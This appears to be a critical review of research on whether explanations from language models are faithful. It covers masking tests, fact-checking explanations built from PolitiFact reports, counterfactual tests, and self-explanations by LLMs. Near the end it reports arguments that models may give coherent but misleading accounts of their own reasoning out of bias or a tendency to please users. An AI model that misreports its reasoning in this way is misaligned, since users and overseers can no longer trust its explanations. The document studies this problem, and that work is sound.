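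The best reply is to train the model on masked text, so that masked inputs resemble its training data. In *Faithfulness Measurable Masked Language Models* (2023), this didn't reduce accuracy, though training took roughly twice as long and was unstable on two tasks. When all the words were masked, models with ordinary training did worse than always guessing the most common label, a clear sign that the masked input itself had distorted their predictions. Models trained on masked text didn't have this problem. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) makes such training part of the definition of faithfulness. Scores must predict the effect of an alteration, and the model must have been trained on alterations of that kind.

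Hsia and colleagues object to a related remedy, retraining a model with the most important words removed, because the retrained model is not the one people wanted to explain. This objection is weaker if developers train on masked text from the start and then use that same model. But training this way doesn't help with the many models already in use, including those in the 2020 study.

That study partly guards against this problem by comparing each technique with random scores at the same levels of masking. If the strangeness of the masked text alone caused the fall in performance, random masking should cause a similar fall. On e-SNLI and the tweets, the best gradient-based techniques did much better than random, so their scores probably contain real information about the model. BERT's results on film reviews don't support the same conclusion.

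*Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations* (2026), a case study on breast MRI scans, notes that the results of masking tests also depend on how large the removed pieces are, what replaces them, and whether one measures confidence in the predicted label or the correct one.

Huang and Chan (2026), in *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information*, found a flaw in a gentler method, which keeps each word with a probability equal to its saliency score. A technique that gives high scores to everything keeps more of the text, so the model's output changes less and the technique appears more faithful. On film reviews, random scores kept about 80 words on average and most gradient-based techniques about 20, and random scores came out ahead of them. Huang and Chan correct for this by raising all of a technique's scores to a power α, chosen so that every technique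 keeps the same expected share of words, π:

average of (score^α) = π

Huang and Chan applied the corrected measure to two newer language models, Llama and Mistral. No technique was clearly the best at finding words sufficient for the model's output, and techniques generally beat random scores only when more than half of the words remained. Huang and Chan couldn't tell whether this was because the models need a lot of context or because the techniques rank the most important words badly.

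Faithfulness can also be tested by creating cases where the model's answer shows which text it used. Sun's doctoral thesis, *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), which Atanasova co-supervised, describes experiments in which a passage contradicts what a model learned in training. If the model would have answered "Havana" from memory but answers "Accra" after reading a passage that says so, it must have used the passage, and a good explanation should highlight "Accra". Across five models and four datasets, gradient-based techniques were poor at highlighting the text the model had used. Techniques could fail at this even when they scored well on masking-based faithfulness. The position of the relevant text and the length of the input also affected every technique. These results challenge the 2020 conclusion more strongly than the objection about strange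 inputs does, because they don't depend on masking.

### When the measure becomes the goal

Another problem with the training experiments is that a model trained to score well on a measure will usually do so, whether or not it has the quality the measure is meant to capture. Atanasova and colleagues acknowledge this by calling their tests of the three properties a control experiment, since they expected those figures to improve. In their model, the same network selects the sentences and answers from the shortened document, so training could raise the faithfulness reward by improving the selection or by changing how the network handles documents with missing sentences.

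The best reply is that results also improved on measures outside the three goals. Explanations matched human choices slightly better, and data consistency training raised the macro F1 for answers on film reviews from 87.4 to 90.0. But on FEVER and MultiRC the answers improved by at most 0.7 points, and training for some of the goals made them worse. Moreover, better answers are not evidence that the explanations are more faithful.

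A more direct check is to train on one measure of faithfulness and test on others. Sun did this for the step-by-step reasoning that language models write before answering, using six measures and three models. Gains on one measure that alters the text usually did not carry over to others of the same kind. Training on a measure that removes knowledge from the model gave more consistent gains. These findings may not apply to explanations made of selected sentences, which are a different kind of text. However, Atanasova and colleagues tested faithfulness only with the measure they had trained on, so their results cannot rule out the same problem.

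## Written explanations for verdicts, and whether they are faithful

Readers who want to know why a claim is false usually want an argument in sentences, which highlighted words don't provide. In *Generating Fact Checking Explanations* (2020), Atanasova and her co-authors trained a model to produce such an argument along with its verdict. ELLIS singled out this task in its award announcement.

### Choosing four sentences from a journalist's report

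The training material comes from PolitiFact, an American website whose journalists check political claims. A PolitiFact article discusses the evidence at length, summarises the main reasons at the end, and gives one of six verdicts: true, mostly true, half true, barely true, false or "pants on fire". LIAR-PLUS, a dataset of 12,836 claims from PolitiFact, separates the summary from the rest of the report and omits summary sentences whose wording reveals the verdict. Reports average 904 words and summaries 89.

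One claim is that America's last major oil spill from a drilling accident happened in 1969. The report mentions later spills and quotes scientists who think a spill's volume has little to do with its impact. The journalist uses both points in the summary to explain the verdict of "half true".

The model selects the four sentences of the report that could best stand in for the journalist's summary, rather than writing its own explanation. To create training examples, a program picked the sentences from each report that overlapped most with the summary, as measured by ROUGE. ROUGE-1 counts the words that two texts share, ROUGE-2 counts shared pairs of neighbouring words, and ROUGE-L uses the longest series of words that appears in both texts in the same order. Each gives an F1 score, here from 0 to 100. ROUGE is a crude measure of meaning. "The spill was large" and "the spill was small" contradict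 each other, but have a ROUGE-1 score of 75 because they share three of their four words.

DistilBERT, a smaller version of BERT, reads the claim and the report. One branch of the model then scores each sentence for the explanation, and another predicts the verdict. Between them, a "cross-stitch" layer mixes the numbers that the two branches have computed (their features):

mixed explanation features = a × explanation features + b × verdict features

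mixed verdict features = c × explanation features + d × verdict features

The model learns a, b, c and d during training, and so learns how much each task should borrow from the other. Each branch has two sets of features, one for its own task and one for what the tasks have in common, and further learned weights combine them. Training minimises the errors on both tasks together:

total loss = 0.9 × explanation loss + 0.1 × verdict loss

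The researchers found these weights by trial and error. The best ones brought the two losses to roughly the same scale.

They compared this joint model with one trained only to select sentences. Three annotators also ranked both models' explanations and the journalist's summary for 40 claims, without knowing which was which. Ties were possible, and a lower average rank is better.

| Measure | Selection only | Joint model | Journalist's summary |
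|---|---|---|---|
| ROUGE-1 (higher is better) | 35.70 | 35.13 | – |
| ROUGE-2 (higher is better) | 13.51 | 12.90 | – |
| Rank for covering the important points | 1.89 | 1.68 | 1.48 |
| Rank for avoiding redundancy | 1.75 | 1.79 | 1.48 |
| Rank for avoiding contradictions | 1.40 | 1.48 | 1.45 |
| Overall rank | 2.03 | 1.90 | 1.58 |

Both models scored much higher on ROUGE-1 than the report's first four sentences, which scored 28.11. Joint training slightly reduced the overlap with the journalist's summary, but the annotators ranked the jointly trained model's explanations better on coverage and overall. Atanasova concludes that ROUGE may be a poor guide to how informative an explanation is, which seems right.

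The evidence that joint training helps is weaker. Agreement between the annotators, measured by Krippendorff's alpha, was only 0.26 for coverage, 0.32 for the overall ranking and −0.1 for contradictions. All three annotators favoured the joint model on coverage, but one ranked it slightly worse overall.

In a second exercise, two annotators read explanations and guessed whether each claim was true or false. Both guessed correctly for 30.0% of the joint model's explanations, 23.7% of the other model's and 40.3% of the journalists' summaries. Judging by these percentages, there were about 80 explanations of each kind, so the joint model led the other model by about five explanations.

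The main limit is that the model starts from a finished human fact check. A journalist has already found the sources, weighed them and argued for a conclusion, so the method can shorten an existing fact check but can't explain a verdict on a new claim. Even with this help, the models predicted verdicts poorly. On the validation set (data set aside for tuning), macro F1 was 0.313 for a model trained only on verdicts and 0.321 for the joint model.

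The model gets many verdicts wrong, so it matters whether the four sentences explain its verdict or the journalist's. They come from the journalist's argument, and explanations did better in the guessing exercise when they led readers to the journalist's verdict. If the model wrongly labels a claim true, a faithful explanation should show what led to that label, and would probably lead readers to the wrong answer. The branch that predicts the verdict also reads the whole report, so it doesn't have to rely on the selected sentences. In the later model trained on diagnostic properties, the sentence scores at least feed into the answer.

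### Smoother text and lost facts

Sentences taken from different parts of a report often read badly together. Jolly, Atanasova and Augenstein tried to fix this with a program that edits the selected sentences without using examples of good edits. They tested it on LIAR-PLUS and on PubHealth, a dataset of about 12,300 health-related claims with journalists' explanations.

At each of 220 steps, the program picks a random phrase and either deletes it, moves it or inserts a word before it. It then scores the new text:

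score = fluency^1.5 × keyword similarity × overall similarity^1.2 × shortness^1.4 × number of names^0.95

Language models estimate how fluent the text is and how close it remains to the original. The program accepts an insertion only if it raises the score by more than 10%, but accepts a deletion that lowers the score by less than 3% or a move that lowers it by less than 6%. Other software then corrects the grammar and paraphrases the result.

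The edited text was shorter and easier to read. Its score on the Flesch scale, which is higher for text with shorter words and sentences, rose from 58.82 to 66.34 on LIAR-PLUS and from 48.63 to 61.39 on PubHealth. Scores above 60 indicate plain English that young teenagers can follow.

Two annotators per dataset compared the edited and unedited explanations for 40 claims. On PubHealth, both preferred the edited text overall (62.5% to 35.0% for one and 67.5% to 25.0% for the other, with the rest ties). On LIAR-PLUS, both preferred the unedited text (57.5% to 42.5% and 62.5% to 15.0%), probably mainly because editing lost information, since they almost never thought the edited version covered the important points better. They disagreed about whether editing had made the LIAR-PLUS explanations more fluent.

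An example from PubHealth shows how fluent text can become inaccurate. The claim is that the media covered up an incident in which Muslim men fired on hikers in California. The selected sentences included the fact that police found no evidence of a crime by the men they had detained. The phrase editor garbled this into a crime by "any of the subjects on campers and hikers". The paraphraser then produced a grammatical sentence in which there was no evidence of a crime by "any of the campers or hikers". This put the supposed victims in the place of the suspects and hid an error that a reader might otherwise have noticed. The final version also omits that the police released the men.

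Atanasova's thesis presents this example and another as cases where editing preserved the information needed for the fact check, which is hard to accept. The other example concerns a claim that COVID-19 might soon no longer count as an epidemic in the United States because of its low death rate. The selected text reports that deaths had fallen but remained at the epidemic threshold, and the edited version omits the part about the threshold. The scoring formula can easily miss such errors because it doesn't check who did what or whether a statement is still true.

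The sentences in an explanation also need to work together as an argument. For PolitiHop, Ostrowski, Atanasova and colleagues had annotators read PolitiFact articles on 500 claims and mark sets of sentences that were sufficient for the verdict. Only 24.8% of the claims needed just one sentence, compared with 83.2% in FEVER. The researchers tested BERT, which reads each sentence separately, and Transformer-XH, which passes information between sentences. After training on both LIAR-PLUS and PolitiHop, Transformer-XH found a complete set and gave the right verdict for 24.5% of the test claims, and BERT did so for 23.5%. Atanasova credits the best performance to the design that connects sentences, but the difference is two claims out of 200, from one training run each, and BERT also reached 24.5% when trained on PolitiHop alone. Training on LIAR-PLUS first had a clearer benefit, raising Transformer-XH's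 macro F1 for verdicts from 43.3 to 57.3, though a human annotator reached 76.3.

### Two tests for written explanations

The thesis left to future work the question of whether explanations learned from human examples are faithful. Atanasova, Camburu and colleagues (2023) addressed it with two tests in *Faithfulness Tests for Natural Language Explanations*. They trained models based on Google's T5 language model to answer questions and write explanations, usually one sentence long, and then applied the tests to these models.

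The counterfactual test inserts a word or short phrase that changes the model's answer, then checks whether the new explanation mentions it. In one example, the model reads that a man in a black suit is playing an instrument and has to decide whether "a tall person in a suit" follows. It answers "neutral", because not all men are tall. When the test inserts "blue" before "suit", the model switches to "contradiction". That is the right answer, since the suit is black, but the model's explanation is "A man is not a tall person", which doesn't mention "blue".

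The researchers inserted random adjectives and adverbs, as well as words chosen by a separate model trained for the purpose. The table gives the combined results. The ranges cover four designs, which varied in whether one model or two produced the answer and explanation, and whether the predicted answer was used to generate the explanation.

| Dataset and task | Examples where an insertion changed the answer | Of these, examples with an explanation that omitted the insertion |
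|---|---|---|
| e-SNLI, natural language inference | 61–67% | 49–58% |
| CoS-E, common-sense questions | 57–67% | 82–88% |
| ComVE, spotting the sentence that defies common sense | 58–63% | 74–84% |

No design was consistently more faithful than the others. The percentages don't estimate how many of a model's explanations are unfaithful in ordinary use, because the test searches for failures and would find more with more insertions. A manual check of 800 examples found no explanations that paraphrased the inserted words, so simple word matching was adequate here.

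The second test turns the explanation into a new input. If the stated reasons were enough for the original answer, the model should give the same answer again. Asked which of "Giraffes have long necks" and "Monkeys have long necks" contradicts common sense, one model correctly chose the second, explaining that "Monkeys have short necks." When the researchers replaced the sentence about giraffes with this explanation, the model rejected the explanation instead, on the grounds that "Monkeys have long necks."

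This test found unfaithful explanations for 23% to 40% of ComVE examples, depending on the design. For e-SNLI, the researchers could rebuild fewer than half of the inputs, because the method relies on explanations that follow set patterns such as "X is the same as Y". The test found unfaithful explanations for 8% to 10% of all e-SNLI examples, or roughly a fifth of those the researchers could rebuild. The paper's text gives a maximum of 14% for e-SNLI, but its results table shows 9.7%. The researchers couldn't apply the test to CoS-E.

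A failure on either test does not prove that an explanation is unfaithful. Atanasova and colleagues acknowledge that an inserted word might make the model rely on a different part of the input, so an explanation that mentions that part could be faithful. They expect such cases to be rare but didn't check. Some insertions also produce odd text, such as "a semi-formal drummer", and the rebuilt inputs may be as unlike the model's training data as masked text is. The researchers also didn't test any explanations of fact-checking verdicts.

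### Consistent answers and inner workings

In *On Measuring Faithfulness or Self-consistency of Natural Language Explanations*, Parcalabescu and Frank (2023) make the more basic objection that both tests measure whether a model's answers and explanations are consistent with each other, since they compare only its inputs and outputs. A model could pass even if it produced its answer and the matching explanation through quite different processes. Parcalabescu and Frank conclude that nobody can judge faithfulness without looking inside the model, and that even then it is unclear how similar the two processes would have to be.

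Their own measure, CC-SHAP, uses Shapley values to estimate how much each input word contributed to the answer and to the explanation, then compares the two patterns. If "blue" strongly influenced the answer but hardly affected the explanation, the score falls. CC-SHAP doesn't require inserting words or depend on whether the explanation repeats a particular word. But they call it only a measure of self-consistency, because similar patterns of influence don't prove that the model reasoned in the same way both times.

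Parcalabescu and Frank also ran the existing tests on the same 11 open language models and five tasks. The tests often gave different results for the same model and data, even though they are all supposed to measure faithfulness. CC-SHAP agreed most with the counterfactual test. Models adapted for chat were more self-consistent than their base versions, but the results were inconclusive about whether model size had an effect.

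The objection is convincing about good scores, and Atanasova and colleagues had already written that a model with a perfect score might still give unfaithful explanations. It weakens their main finding less, because that finding rests on failures, and Parcalabescu and Frank themselves treat self-consistency as necessary for faithfulness. If inserting "blue" changes a model's answer but the explanation cites height instead, the explanation is flawed, unless the insertion had one of the side effects described above.

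### Language models explaining their own answers

Current language models will explain their answers when asked, and researchers call these self-explanations. In *Self-Critique and Refinement for Faithful Natural Language Explanations*, Wang and Atanasova (2025) tried to improve such explanations without further training. The model answers, explains its answer, receives feedback on the explanation and rewrites it, and can repeat the last two steps. The feedback is either the model's own written criticism or a list of the input words that mattered most to the answer, according to a saliency technique.

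They report that the models could make their explanations more faithful in this way. The list of important words is the more interesting kind of feedback, because it provides evidence about the model's behaviour that doesn't depend on the model's own account. But the list is only as good as the technique that produces it, and Sun found that gradient-based techniques were poor at identifying the text a model had used. The feedback may also improve the score more than the explanation, because an explanation that names more of the input's words is more likely to pass the counterfactual test, whether or not it describes their role correctly.

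The subject has remained central to Atanasova's work. Her list of invited talks includes "When Explanations Lie", which she gave at an ELLIS workshop on the safety and security of language models in December 2025 and again in Helsinki in March 2026. Her CV also lists a 2026 grant of 3.8 million Danish kroner to study how deception emerges when people interact with AI.

Other researchers disagree about how much self-explanations are worth. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) judges a model's self-explanations by whether they help a second model predict what the first will do. They helped for every model studied, raising prediction accuracy by 3.8 to 10.8 percentage points. For the best models, they corrected about a third of the predictions that were wrong without them. Larger models in the Qwen 3 family gave more helpful explanations, but commercial models showed no clear trend with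 size, and more reasoning before answering helped little.

This is good evidence that self-explanations contain information about how models behave. The test is also more practical than looking for one inserted word, since people often want an explanation to know what to expect from a system. The result doesn't fully answer Parcalabescu and Frank, because a description can predict behaviour without matching the process behind it. Even for the best models, about two-thirds of the wrong predictions stayed wrong.

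*From Plausible to Actionable* (2026), a position paper, is more sceptical. It argues that self-explanations are unlikely to come from genuine introspection, and that a model may give a coherent but misleading reason because of bias or a tendency to please the user. It adds that asking for an explanation can itself change the answer. Even a neutral phrase like "Please answer this question" can make a model less accurate. This is a problem for any test that uses changed answers to infer what the model relied on, including the 2023 counterfactual test, because the answer may have changed for reasons unrelated to the meaning of the added words. The random insertions in that test don't rule this out, because the researchers counted them as failures too instead of using them to estimate how often an irrelevant word changes the answer.
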